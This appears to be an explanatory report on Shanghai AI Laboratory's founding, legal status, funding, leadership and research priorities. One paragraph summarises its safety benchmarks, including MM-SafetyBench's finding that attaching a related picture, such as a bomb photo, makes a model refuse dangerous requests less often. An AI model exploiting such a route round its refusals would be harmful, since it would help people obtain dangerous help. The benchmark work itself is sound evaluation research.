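# Shanghai AI Laboratory: legal status, funding and ties to the Chinese state

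## The laboratory and its founding in 2020

Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (上海人工智能实验室) is a government-funded research institution in Shanghai. It trains large AI models, including the Intern family, builds software and databases for scientists, and publishes tests of how safely AI systems behave. The city's acting mayor unveiled it in July 2020. Its first director was Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the computer vision company SenseTime, who died in late 2023. Zhou Bowen, a former IBM researcher, had succeeded him by mid-2024.

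*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 study of Chinese bodies whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that the laboratory's website gives its aims as supporting China's AI industry and becoming a "globally renowned source of original AI theories and technologies". Safety is not its stated purpose. In June 2025 the laboratory was recruiting people to work on large models, embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots and other physical machines), trustworthy AI, AI for science, and AI systems and data, according to a hiring notice republished in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab launches summer recruitment for global research talent* (2025).

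Chinese official media now write most warmly about the laboratory's science work. In an article that appears in Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026), reporters for the state magazine Outlook Weekly described a database called Sciverse, which draws on more than 25 million scientific papers, and a platform called DeepLink, which lets researchers schedule jobs across ordinary supercomputers and AI computing clusters. They also described a project with China University of Petroleum and an energy-storage company, whose results are already in use at a megawatt-hour-scale power station. The article is promotional (the reporters write that the storage work broke an "impossible triangle" of efficiency, safety and lifespan), so it is better evidence of what the laboratory works on than of how well the work turned out.

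The laboratory's most widely used product for safety testing is probably OpenCompass, which it first put online in July 2023. OpenCompass ranks Chinese and foreign language models on existing benchmarks, or fixed sets of test questions. Most of these measure ability, but six measure safety, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The laboratory's researchers have also written their own tests. MM-SafetyBench showed that a model refuses a dangerous request less often when a related picture is attached, such as a photograph of a bomb with a question about making one. SALAD-Bench covers toxic text, help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and manipulation of users. FLAMES scores Chinese-language models on fairness, safety, morality, data protection and legality, and its morality category includes "essential traditional Chinese values" such as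 harmony and courtesy.

The laboratory's status matters partly because of that last detail. A body close to the Chinese state may judge what counts as a safe or moral answer differently from a university in Britain. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* raises this caveat about a different government-linked evaluator, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, but it applies equally to the laboratory.

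A laboratory's position within the Chinese state can also determine whether foreign institutes will work with it. When AI safety institutes from nine countries and the EU first met as a network in November 2024, China was absent, and observers wondered which Chinese body might eventually join. MERICS, a Berlin-based China think tank, argued in its *Profile* of Shanghai AI Laboratory that the laboratory would matter whatever Beijing decided, and that engaging with it would be in Europe's interest. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* also puts it among the five most promising partners for foreign institutes. The same study rates Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen as less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military, although its director has written at length about losing control of AI.

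Neither the 2025 hiring notice nor the employer profile that Shanghai AI Laboratory placed on a university jobs site includes a headcount. The notice lists six kinds of post, from "leading scientist" through postdoctoral researchers and engineers to administrative staff, plus specialists who turn research into products. The laboratory also has sites outside Shanghai, and in 2021 Tang spoke of a network of centres in Beijing, Hangzhou and other major cities, with a further base in Hong Kong.

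### The unveiling

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) is an annual event in Shanghai that combines a trade fair, an academic meeting and a stage for government announcements. The city government hosts it with national bodies including the National Development and Reform Commission, China's central economic planning ministry. Much of the third conference, in 2020, took place online because of the pandemic. WAIC has grown a great deal since then. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) reports that more than 400,000 people came in person in July 2026, and Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations. The laboratory's leaders have remained prominent at the conference. In July 2025 Zhou held a public dialogue there with the Nobel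 laureate Geoffrey Hinton, which Shanghai Municipal Government publicised in *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025).

Gong Zheng unveiled the laboratory on 11 July 2020, the closing day of that year's conference. He was acting mayor and deputy secretary of the city's Communist Party committee, Ma and Yi (2020) reported in a Shanghai newspaper the next day. At the same ceremony, investors and companies signed eight investment-fund projects and 36 industrial projects worth more than 30 billion yuan in total ($4.3 billion at the conversion in China Daily's *Lin-gang Special Area signs on 2 AI projects at WAIC* (2020)). Ma and Yi mentioned a Baidu centre for the company's PaddlePaddle software and a Huawei centre for its Kunpeng and Ascend chips.

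The 30 billion yuan covers the funds and industrial projects, and no report of the ceremony assigns any of it to the laboratory. The laboratory was one of several bodies that the city presented that day. *Shanghai launches dedicated AI lab at WAIC* (He, 2020) also lists an industry association, an "empowerment center" in the Zhangjiang technology district, and Baiyulan Open AI Lab, an open-source institute with a name similar to the laboratory's.

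City leaders had described their aims for AI in general over the previous two days. Li Qiang, then Shanghai's Party secretary and a Politburo member, opened the conference by calling AI an important carrier of scientific and technological cooperation, according to *The Cloud Summit of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference 2020 opened* (SHEITC, 2020), a notice from the city's economy and information technology commission. Chen Mingbo, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, promised that Shanghai's AI would be world-leading by 2025, according to *Development of Shanghai's AI industry to become world leading by 2025* (He, 2020).

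In its science plan for 2021 to 2025, the city acknowledged that Shanghai was weak in basic science, core technologies and software, and that its companies had too little capacity and motivation to innovate (*Shanghai Municipal "14th Five-Year" Plan*, 2021, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre). Its remedies included bringing universities, companies and "new research institutes" together. In its employer profile, the laboratory promises "pioneering contributions on original theories and key technologies", which closely corresponds to the weaknesses listed in the plan. It seems likely that the city wanted an institution to do the long-range research that its companies were not doing, but this is an inference from the similarity between the two texts, and the plan came a year after the laboratory's unveiling.

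### Who founded it

The 2020 reports do not name any university or company as a founder. Ma and Yi named only Gong Zheng in connection with the laboratory, as did He's English account. Both accounts mention Baidu and Huawei only as signatories of industrial projects. Anyone who lists the two companies among the laboratory's founders has probably confused the signing of those projects with the laboratory's part of the same ceremony.

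The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) is the laboratory's best-documented university partner, though it became one after the founding. According to CUHK, it signed a strategic cooperation agreement with the laboratory on 6 January 2021, and the two opened a joint institute on the Hong Kong campus that September. At the opening, Tang said the laboratory was "strategically collaborating with top universities at home and abroad" (CUHK, 2021). Shanghai's science chief, Zhang Quan, also spoke, and an official from Beijing's liaison office in Hong Kong attended.

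SenseTime's founder was the laboratory's first director, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* identifies some researchers with ties to both organisations, though it does not try to measure the overlap. These links are between individuals and do not make SenseTime a founder of the laboratory.

### City, ministries and Party

Chinese science policy has a local and a national tier, and the Communist Party has authority over both. Shanghai's government has its own science department, the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality (STCSM), and its own funds. Article 5 of Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai Regulations on Promoting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) requires the city government to strengthen its leadership over AI industry development.

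The national ministries work under the State Council, China's cabinet. They write national plans, run national programmes, and give cities permission to try things. For example, according to the five-year plan, the State Council authorised Shanghai to go first with ten major reforms and approved 56 local measures for wider adoption, 12 of which came from Shanghai's experience. The national laboratories, the most prestigious institutions, also belong to this tier, and the plan describes them as the leaders of a "national strategic S&T force".

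The Party is present at each level. A city's Party secretary outranks its mayor, which is why Li Qiang gave the opening speech in 2020 while Gong Zheng unveiled the plaque. Senior officials usually hold both Party and government posts, as Gong did. The Party also handles some AI regulation directly. For example, an office of the municipal Party committee publishes Shanghai's count of registered generative AI services, which was 157 in April 2026.

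The documents do not show that any national ministry helped to found the laboratory. The Outlook Weekly article lists what each ministry has done for AI in Shanghai. The National Development and Reform Commission co-hosts WAIC. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supported a pilot zone for AI applications in Pudong, the city's eastern district. The Ministry of Science and Technology supported a second pilot zone, for "next-generation" AI, and the Ministry of Education supported a new training institute. The list does not include the laboratory, although the same article praises the laboratory's research at length.

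Descriptions of the laboratory as backed by the science ministries therefore go beyond the evidence. City funding is well documented, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says only that the laboratory "may" receive national funding, depending largely on whether unofficial sources are right to call it a national laboratory.

Some evidence does suggest national involvement in the founding. The employer profile describes the laboratory as "positioned as a national-level new-type research institute". Tang called it a "new national research institution" in 2021, and his hosts in Hong Kong called it a "national research unit". Officials in Beijing probably at least tolerated a city body using such titles for years, and a ministry may well have approved the project in advance, which a short newspaper item about a plaque would not necessarily mention. But none of these descriptions includes the name of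 a ministry, a date or a decision, so national involvement remains plausible but unproven.

### Names and look-alikes

The laboratory goes by several names. Foreign analysts tend to use the abbreviation SHLAB, which matches its web address. PJLab comes from its email domain, which the 2025 hiring notice still used. PJ stands for Pujiang, and some people use the name Pujiang Laboratory for the same institution, while *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes Pujiang Laboratory as "closely associated" with it. A drafting list for one technical standard names the laboratory as Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center.

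Several other Shanghai bodies have names close enough to cause mistakes:

- The Shanghai Academy of AI for Science belongs to the orbit of Fudan University, which set it up with the city in 2023. Shanghai Municipal Government's *SAIS builds AI-for-science ecosystem in Shanghai* (2026) describes the start-ups that it incubates, and Lin (2026) reported that it had opened a materials laboratory that runs experiments without human operators. Its subject overlaps with the laboratory's science work, but a city industry guide from the Shanghai Municipal Government lists the two separately.
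- The Shanghai Innovation Institute is mainly a school. The Ministry of Education and the city founded it in September 2024, according to Jiemian News' *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence*. It picks doctoral students through boot camps with 31 universities and admitted about 800 of more than 3,300 applicants in its first year, as Zhuang, in *Shanghai tests new model to train AI scientist-entrepreneurs*, reported.
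- The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute is the easiest to confuse with the laboratory. It dates from 2019, and its founders were the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, according to UNIDO's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*. South-South Galaxy's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* has a longer list: the university, the city's Minhang District, the state-owned Lingang Group and SenseTime.

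Even Chinese state media have confused the last of these with the Laboratory. The English text of the Outlook Weekly article credits a programme for scientific AI, the "AGI4S Qomolangma Plan", to the Research Institute near the top and to the Laboratory further down. The programme is probably the Laboratory's, since the surrounding paragraphs cover its other science platforms. The Chinese names distinguish the two more clearly than the English ones, since the Laboratory is a 实验室 (shiyanshi) and the Research Institute is a 研究院 (yanjiuyuan).

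In July 2024, the laboratory and the city government announced a "Shanghai AI Safety and Governance Laboratory". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* describes it as a collaboration between the two and speculates that it may be a bid to become China's officially endorsed AI safety institute.

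## Its legal form as a new-type research institution

The laboratory's employer profile describes it as a "new-type research institute", and MERICS counts it among China's "New R&D Institutes". New-type research institution (新型研发机构) is a policy category that includes state bodies, private non-profits and limited companies, so neither description identifies the laboratory's legal form. That form matters more than the label because it affects who can remove the laboratory's director, approve its spending or shut it down.

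### The national rules

China's Ministry of Science and Technology defined new-type research institutions in September 2019, ten months before Gong Zheng unveiled the laboratory. Its *Guiding Opinions on Promoting the Development of New-Style Research and Development Institutions* defines them as independent legal entities that carry out scientific research and technological innovation and provide R&D services. They should have more than one kind of investor, hire flexibly and operate on market principles. They can register as private non-profits (officially "non-enterprise units" or "social service institutions"), public institutions or companies.

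A new-type research institution can belong to the state while following looser rules on staff and money. The ministry lists public institutions among the permitted forms, and government departments create and lead public institutions, as a CSET footnote explains. CSET's description of new-type institutions as "not state-run", in the introduction to its translation, is therefore too simple.

The ministry prefers to have a council take the main decisions and a head carry them out. CSET translates 理事会 (council) as "board of directors", but the Chinese original, *关于促进新型研发机构发展的指导意见* (2019), uses the term for both a non-profit's council and a company's board. The council's members should include the funders, experts from industry and the research field, and representatives of the institution. The council chooses the head, amends the articles of association, and reviews development plans, budgets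 and pay. The head runs research and daily business, usually serves as legal representative (the person who acts for the institution in law), and answers to the council. A separate committee advises on strategy, scientific questions and research ethics.

The laboratory may not have such a council. The ministry asks for one only where an institution has several investors, and even then only "in principle". No founder other than the city is known. If the city is the only founder, it could have left out the council without departing from the ministry's opinions.

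The ministry's principle is that whoever establishes an institution can dissolve it. The founder or supervising body must also support the institution's operations, keep it focused on research, innovation and R&D services, and stop it from expanding into other fields, which the ministry does not define. Writing industry standards is clearly acceptable, since the ministry lists it among the activities open to qualifying institutions, and MERICS reports that the laboratory leads Chinese standards work relevant to large language models. Public argument about how fast AI should develop is not on the ministry's list. A founder who disliked such argument could cite the restriction on other fields, although this is an interpretation of the text and not a known case.

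Every new-type institution should also have a Communist Party organisation. The ministry calls it a "battlefield bastion" and expects it to provide political guidance and ensure that the institution follows the Party's leadership. The opinions do not give this organisation a vote on the budget or the choice of head, both of which the council formally decides. This division of powers may make little difference in a state-founded body, because the founder is itself under Party leadership.

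The ministry allows much more freedom in hiring and pay. Institutions recruit openly, set wages by market comparison and tie pay to performance. They can reward staff with shares, stock options or part of a project's income when research reaches the market, and university employees can work for them part-time under contract. They also choose their own research topics and reorganise their teams freely. Their income can come from funders, technical contracts, government purchases and research grants, and local governments may pay for buildings, equipment and running costs.

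The ministry's guiding opinions are a document that local governments "may refer to" when they write their own policies. The ministry encourages institutions to publish annual reports and other important information but does not require it, so an institution that publishes neither its accounts nor its headcount does not violate the opinions.

### Shanghai's rules and the "three no's"

Three constraints make it hard for ordinary Chinese public institutions to compete with technology companies for staff. Their administrative rank places them and their leaders in the same hierarchy as government departments, a staffing quota (编制) fixes the number of permanent posts, and a ceiling limits total performance pay. Shanghai exempts some research bodies from all three under what officials call the "three no's" (三不机制).

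The city was already piloting the exemption in 2019, under its *Opinions on Further Deepening Reform of the Science and Technology System* (关于进一步深化科技体制机制改革增强科技创新中心策源能力的意见, 2019). The document has a Party committee serial number and contains 25 measures, so it is probably what the city's five-year science plan calls the "25 Scientific Reforms". Under one measure, the city would experiment, institute by institute, with giving "strategic" scientific bodies no rank, no quota, and no limits on posts or total pay. It would also give them long-term funding and a single comprehensive budget. In the same measure, the city promises to help build national laboratories.

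A separate measure gives new-type institutions tax relief and the same treatment as public research institutions when they apply for projects or professional titles. It also lets the government directly commission work from those in frontier or disruptive technology, which officials decide case by case. Another measure lets foreigners with permanent residence serve as legal representatives of new-type institutions.

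In July 2020, a new-type institution was free of administrative rank, staffing quotas and pay ceilings only if the city also treated it as a strategic body. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress's *Regulations on Promoting the Construction of a Science and Technology Innovation Center* (上海市推进科技创新中心建设条例, 2020), which took effect ten weeks before the laboratory's unveiling, did not change this. The legislature allowed new-type institutions to apply directly for registration, loosened limits on their share of state assets, and told departments to find new ways of funding them. It also required anyone doing AI research, whatever their legal form, to carry out ethics reviews under national and city rules. The city probably treated the laboratory as a strategic body, given how prominently it launched it, but no published decision confirms this.

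Shanghai later brought the two policies together. According to Chen Yi (陈怡) and Sun Jiaxun (孙佳逊) of the Shanghai broadcaster Kankanews, new city opinions allowed a new-type institution to be a "three no's" public institution, a private non-profit or a company. STCSM used this definition in its trial *Measures for the Registration and Performance Evaluation of New-Type R&D Institutions* (上海市新型研发机构备案与绩效评价管理办法（试行）, 2023) and kept it in the current *Measures* (上海市新型研发机构备案与绩效评价管理办法, 2025), which run from January 2026 to the end of 2030. An ordinary public institution with a rank and a quota now falls outside the category. If the laboratory is a public institution that Shanghai still classes as new-type, it should be exempt from all three constraints.

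STCSM also separates institutions that carry out national or city "strategic tasks" from those with private founders. Private founders apply through their district and must show, among other things, at least 20 research staff, 300 square metres of premises and research equipment worth 1 million yuan. City and district departments set up the strategic institutions on their own initiative and enter them directly on STCSM's register. Since January 2026, STCSM has had to assess and approve each one first, a step the 2023 version did not mention. Strategic institutions with a task-based budget skip the annual evaluation, in which other institutions compete for grants of up to 5 million yuan.

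Chen and Sun reported a target of 20 new-type research institutions of international standing and 200 privately founded ones by 2025. STCSM had registered only 36 in all, according to its report for 2025. If the laboratory is among them, it is probably registered as one of the strategic institutions that the authorities set up themselves.

### The entity behind the name

Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the public name of a legal entity called the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center (上海人工智能创新中心). The best evidence is that the standards drafting list uses that name for the laboratory. The Shanghai Municipal Government also lists a centre of that name among the new research institutes in its 2021–2025 science plan. Chinese institutions can use a public name that differs from the one on their registration certificate, and a standards committee has good reason to ask for the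 registered name.

A single drafting list could be wrong, and similar names are weak evidence in a city that also has a Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. The Innovation Center might be a separate body that shares some people with the laboratory, or the city might have created it to employ staff and sign contracts on the laboratory's behalf. In the second case, the distinction between the two would hardly matter in practice, because whoever controlled the Innovation Center would control the laboratory's contracts and payroll.

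If the Innovation Center is the legal entity, it is most likely a public institution. The city launched the laboratory, no private founder is known, and STCSM's measures describe strategic institutions as set up by government departments. It could also be a private non-profit, because the ministry's definition of that form does not exclude institutions that depend on government support. It seems least likely to be a company, because the laboratory's public descriptions present it as a research institute and the 2020 reports of the launch do not mention shareholders.

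The Innovation Center's sponsor and registered capital are still unconfirmed, but they are probably public. China's register of public institutions lists each entity's legal name, sponsor, legal representative and initial funds, so an entry for the Innovation Center would answer both questions. STCSM is the most likely sponsor because it coordinates the planning of strategic institutions, but the sponsor could also be the city government or a district. Patent applications and procurement notices could help show whether the Innovation Center is connected to the laboratory. It would be very hard to argue that the two are separate and unrelated if the laboratory's staff appeared as inventors on patents owned by the Innovation Center, or if the Innovation Center bought equipment for the laboratory's address.

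### Pujiang Laboratory and the three national laboratories

Shanghai has three national laboratories and two local bases of other national laboratories, according to STCSM's reports for 2024 and 2025. STCSM does not name the laboratories where it gives these totals. It describes the city's role as "entrusted management", which appears to mean that the central government leaves part of their management to Shanghai. The city provides stable operating funds and helps staff with residence permits, housing and school places. It is also testing a system that gives researchers a lump sum and a list of forbidden uses, with few other controls on spending.

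Pujiang Laboratory may be one of the three national laboratories. If it is, and if it is the same institution as Shanghai AI Laboratory, then Shanghai AI Laboratory is a national laboratory as well as a city one.

The email domain, the interchangeable use of the two names and Tang's talk of a "national" institution all suggest a single body. The main evidence against this is the employer profile, which describes the laboratory as a "national-level new-type research institute". An institution trying to attract researchers would normally use its most impressive title, and "national laboratory" carries more prestige. Shanghai also treats the two types separately. The city legislature's 2020 regulation covers new-type institutions in Article 14 and national laboratories in Article 23, and STCSM counts them separately.

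The two names could also belong to separate legal bodies with the same staff, an arrangement Chinese officials call "one team, two nameplates" (一套班子、两块牌子). The Innovation Center would then be a city institution with its own registration, and the same people would carry out national tasks as Pujiang Laboratory. This would explain the email domain, the national titles, the city funding and the phrase "closely associated" in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. Entrusted management makes the arrangement easier, because Shanghai would already be managing both bodies. However, this explanation is flexible enough to fit almost any evidence, and confirming it would require a document that names both bodies.

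Finally, the two could be separate institutions that cooperate and share some researchers. Their different legal categories support this, as does the laboratory's absence from Outlook Weekly's list of ministry projects in Shanghai. But it is hard to see why an independent institution would give its staff email addresses under another institution's name, unless one grew out of the other.

The most likely of these explanations seems to be that the same staff work under two names, but the evidence is inconclusive. An official list of national laboratories would help settle the question, and an appointment notice giving one person both titles would help more. If the laboratory is also a national laboratory, central authorities probably have a say over its main tasks and its director, and Shanghai probably manages it partly on their behalf. If Pujiang Laboratory is a separate institution, the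 laboratory's formal superiors are probably all in Shanghai.

### How the form compares with others

Xia Ji, a policy researcher whom Chen and Sun interviewed, called the new-type institution a "four unlikes" (四不像), meaning that it resembles a university, a research institute, a company and a public institution but is not quite any of them. The table compares its two main versions with these familiar forms. The entries for companies follow ordinary Chinese company practice. Those for dismissal are partly inferred, because the rules on new-type institutions cover how a head is chosen but not how one is removed.

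| Legal form | Who can dismiss the head | Who sets pay | Who approves the budget | Who can close it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New-type institution with several funders | The council, by implication | The institution, at market rates, with council review | The council | The founders |
| "Three no's" public institution (probably the laboratory) | The founding department, or a council if there is one | The institution, with no ceiling on the total | The city, through a task-based budget for some strategic institutions | The founding department |
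| Ordinary public institution | The supervising department | The institution, under a ceiling on performance pay | The supervising department and the finance authorities | The founding department |
| University institute | The university or college | The university | The university or college, though the institute may have to raise its own funds | The university or college |
| Company | The board | Management and the board | The board and shareholders | The shareholders |

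The head of an ordinary public institution is an official as well as a manager. Under Shanghai's 2019 opinions, evaluation results affect the institution's budget, its performance pay and the assessment of its "leading cadres". The principal leader needs the supervising department's approval to receive shares as a reward for an invention, and cannot trade them while in office. A "three no's" institution has no rank, so the city can more easily appoint a director from outside the official hierarchy, such as a company founder or a former IBM researcher. The sponsor still has a large say in appointing the director and in whether the director stays.

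The two kinds of public institution now differ less on pay. The city's 2019 opinions let ordinary research institutions leave several payments out of their performance-pay total, including labour fees from competitive projects and rewards for commercialising research. These institutions can also pay a limited number of senior specialists above the ceiling from money they raise themselves. A "three no's" institution does not need these exceptions, because its pay is limited by its budget rather than by a performance-pay total.

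The city keeps most of its influence through the budget. In its 2024 report, STCSM promised "long-cycle" funding to new-type institutions with strategic tasks, which should make it easier for them to hire people and plan research over several years. But the city also sets or agrees the tasks, so an institution on a task-based budget may find it difficult to pursue a project its funder does not want, even if it can organise its research freely. By contrast, reforms for ordinary public institutions have focused on giving them clear charters. The Shanghai Municipal Government General Office's *Several Opinions on Further Loosening Controls* (关于本市进一步放权松绑激发科技创新活力的若干意见, 2023) asks each one to write down its purpose, its scope and its rules for rewarding staff, and asks supervising departments to let it operate accordingly.

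A new-type research institution is an independent legal entity that can hold money and employ people in its own name. This distinguishes it from the "non-entity" institutes at East China Normal University, which exist only with the university's approval. The university's rules (华东师范大学, 2019) give these institutes no administrative rank and no staffing quota, similar to the "three no's", but also no funds and no offices.

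A university institute can also be closed at a much lower level. At the College of Science of the University of Shanghai for Science and Technology (上海理工大学理学院, 2025), the prospective head of an institute applies to create it, the college's Party committee considers the application, and a joint meeting of Party and administrative leaders decides. The same meeting can later alter or close the institute. The laboratory is safer from university politics, since closing it would probably take a decision by a city department or a higher authority. But it is less protected than a company from a change in official priorities. A company whose main investor loses interest can look for other shareholders or rely on income from customers. Under the ministry's principle, the founder of a new-type institution can dissolve it even if it has other income.

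## Who runs the laboratory

The laboratory has had two directors (主任). Tang Xiao'ou held the post until he died in December 2023, and Zhou Bowen, who is also chief scientist, still held it in September 2026. The body that appoints the director, the members of any council and the name of the Party secretary are unconfirmed. Most of the evidence on how the laboratory chooses its work comes from Zhou's interviews and speeches.

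### From Tang to Zhou

Tang was a computer vision researcher and a professor at CUHK. He founded SenseTime in 2014 with people from his university group, and he was its largest shareholder when it listed in Hong Kong in December 2021. It is unclear when he became the laboratory's director, because the 2020 reports of its unveiling do not mention him. He held the post by September 2021, when the laboratory opened its joint institute with CUHK. At that ceremony Hong Kong's innovation secretary, Alfred Sit, called SenseTime "the best illustration of a home-grown unicorn start-up". CUHK's announcement introduced Tang as the laboratory's director but did not mention that he had founded SenseTime or that he taught at the university.

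When Tang died, Leiphone (雷峰网), a Chinese technology news site, mourned him in a headline as a leader of Chinese computer vision. Who ran the laboratory over the following months is unconfirmed. At a Chinese state institution, a deputy director or the Party secretary would usually stand in.

The gap lasted between three and seven months, depending on when Zhou started. His faculty CV, Tsinghua University's *Bowen Zhou*, gives 1 April 2024, while MERICS gives July. Every job on the CV starts on the first day of a month, so "1 April" probably means only "April". Zheng Xiangqi (郑湘琪), in *WAIC 2024* (2024), reported that Zhou spoke at the conference on 4 July as director, his earliest known public appearance in the post. Most likely he took up the post in April and the laboratory presented him to the public at the conference in July.

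Zhou had spent most of his career in companies. He studied electronic engineering at the University of Science and Technology of China, then took a master's degree at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a doctorate at the University of Colorado. He worked at IBM from 2003 to 2017, where he rose from research scientist to director and became chief scientist of the Watson Group, its AI business. He then spent four years as a senior vice-president at JD.com, the Chinese online retailer, where he chaired the technology committee, ran the cloud and AI division and founded the AI research institute. In December 2021 he started his own company, Frontis.ai (衔远科技), and he has been a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing since May 2022, according to *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)* on labindex, an unsigned profile site.

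His CV lists no earlier job in government or the Party. Tang also came from a university and a company. Both men were scientists who had founded AI businesses, which suggests that whoever picks the director values the ability to recruit researchers and deal with industry more than experience as an official.

Zhou spoke as director at the Pujiang Innovation Forum in Shanghai on 12 September 2026, the latest date on which he is confirmed in the post. 上海科技 published the speech in *周伯文：“AGI4S六问”之再思考* (2026).

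Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is easily confused with the laboratory, as Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026) confirms. The same university's *UN University President and UN Under-Secretary-General Tshilidzi Marwala Visits Shanghai AI Laboratory* (2025) calls Song "President of the Shanghai AI Laboratory", which is probably a mistranslation. Song joined the UN's 40-member scientific panel on AI in February 2026, so a reader who trusted the 2025 page would wrongly credit the laboratory with a seat on it.

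Zhou's titles also bear on whether Pujiang Laboratory and Shanghai AI Laboratory are the same institution. *浦江实验室首席科学家周伯文* (newspaper reporter Huang Hai 黄海, 17 July 2026) calls him chief scientist of Pujiang Laboratory, while *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文* (Fan Jialai 范佳来 and Jiang Haixiao 江海啸, 19 July 2026) calls him director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Both articles came from press interviews around that year's WAIC, and Zhou makes the same steam engine comparison in each. He evidently speaks under both names, which makes it more likely that the same staff works under both.

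However, Huang did not call Zhou *director* of Pujiang Laboratory. He may have shortened the title. But if Pujiang Laboratory is a separate legal body, it could have its own director, who would share control of the staff with Zhou, though neither article mentions such a person.

### Who stands above the director

Neither Zhou's CV nor the profiles of him include the name of the body that appointed him. If the laboratory is a public institution belonging to the city, the city government or one of its departments probably appointed him after the municipal Party committee had vetted him, since the Party supervises senior appointments throughout the Chinese state. If it is also a national laboratory, the central authorities probably had a say too. Fan and Jiang described it as a "national-level strategic" scientific force, a phrase usually kept for national laboratories, but this is only slight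 evidence that it is one, because Chinese journalists use such phrases loosely.

It is equally uncertain whether the laboratory has a council. Without one, Zhou would answer directly to officials instead of to a board that also included scientists and people from industry.

Zhou is probably not the Party secretary. Chinese institutions normally put a Party title first when they introduce someone who has one, and his profiles list only "director" and "chief scientist". At the Shanghai Innovation Institute, the city's AI school for doctoral students, the Party secretary, Ding Xiaodong, is also executive vice-dean. In 世界新聞網's *AI時代來臨 最愛偏才與怪才* (2026) he explains how the school picks students and judges research projects, so he clearly takes part in academic management. The laboratory's Party secretary might do the same, or might keep to political supervision and personnel.

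The division of power between the director and the Party committee depends on which of two systems the laboratory uses, and this is unconfirmed. In Chinese public universities, the Party committee makes the main decisions collectively and the president carries them out. In many research institutes, the director decides and the Party committee supervises. Under either system, Party bodies usually discuss large sums of money, senior appointments and major projects before the institution commits to them. Under the first system, a director needs a majority of the committee to change the institution's direction. Under the second, the director can begin such a change alone, but would be unwise not to tell the committee first.

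### How AI for science became the priority

The laboratory's current priority is AI that can carry out scientific research. Zhou told Huang in July 2026 that the laboratory would concentrate on this because AI had become very good at writing computer code but remained poor at research. By his figures, the usable share of AI-written code had risen from under 5% to more than 88% in a year and a half. In a test that the laboratory built with 100 scientists from ten fields, most of the best models scored no more than 50 points. On another test, NatureBench, the best model could not reproduce the result of a paper of the standard published in the journal Nature, even with all the references and data. Zhou put the success rate on complete, real research tasks at about 3%, with little improvement in over a year.

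Zhou concluded from this that "research" would be the next "coding", the field in which AI would improve fastest. He also expected work on research problems to force progress in general abilities, such as long chains of reasoning and self-improvement. The figures come from the laboratory or from Zhou, and an institution that designs its own test can choose a hard one. Still, he argues as a researcher would, and many AI companies would recognise the argument.

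In September he supported the same priority with different evidence. He told the forum that AI now needed only a small fraction of the time people had spent on old scientific problems. His most striking example was a claimed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion, produced by 10,000 AI agents in 88 hours. He acknowledged that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, had not yet confirmed the proof, and that people had framed the question and prepared the data in all his examples. Jiang Qingling's (江庆龄) *周伯文：科学研究是下一个编程* (2026) reported the speech in much the same terms.

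The July and September claims are compatible, since a system can fail at routine research and still succeed on one famous problem with enormous computing power. But Zhou justified the priority in July by AI's weakness at research and in September by its strength, so he had probably settled on the priority before he chose the arguments.

Zhou seems to have settled on it early in his time as director. In 2024 the laboratory began using the term "AGI for Science" (AGI4S) to describe a future in which AI and science improve each other. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad, human-like ability, though Zhou told the forum that his idea does not require AI to have reached that level. In September 2025 he put six open questions about AGI4S to the same forum, and in January 2026 he gave an hour-long invited talk on scientific discovery at AAAI, a large international AI conference.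 That July the laboratory launched Intern Duanyan (书生·端砚), a research platform meant to take a scientist from a hypothesis to a physical experiment. Fan and Jiang describe the platform as the main product of the laboratory's "AGI4S Qomolangma Plan".

Work on AI for science in Shanghai did not start with Zhou, as the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science was founded a year before his appointment. City leaders still promote the field. On 11 September 2026, the day before Zhou's speech, Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, visited the Shanghai Innovation Institute and told it to concentrate on AI for science, support high-risk basic research and serve the country's strategic needs. He linked these instructions to remarks Xi Jinping had made in Shanghai earlier in the year, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *加快向全球顶尖的人工智能学院进发* (2026).

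Chen was speaking to a different institution, and the city has published no order telling the laboratory to take up AI for science. The laboratory may not have needed one, because STCSM ties its long-term funding to strategic tasks, and a director who proposes work the city already wants has an easier time with the budget. Zhou probably had real freedom to decide what AI for science should mean at the laboratory, including which tests to build and which platform to launch. It is much harder to tell whether he could have chosen a subject the city did not care for. His preferences and the city's have matched throughout, and only a documented disagreement would show whose view prevails.

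### What the academic committees decide

Below the director, Zhou says, young researchers have a large say. In the interview with Fan and Jiang, he described a system of academic committees (学术委员会) that was replacing the hierarchy of institute heads and presidents in traditional Chinese research academies. Young researchers in each field nominate the members of its committee, who act like product managers for research, deciding on frontier directions, dividing up resources and evaluating results. They are supposed to ignore "talent hats", the titles that Chinese governments award to favoured scientists, and judge work only by whether it solves a real problem.

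The verb Zhou used, 推举 (tuiju), can mean to elect or merely to recommend, which leaves some doubt about how democratic this is. The young researchers might vote for the committee, or they might suggest names to someone who then appoints it. Zhou also said the system was still displacing the old hierarchy. He did not say how many committees there are, how large their budgets are, or what happens when a committee and the director disagree.

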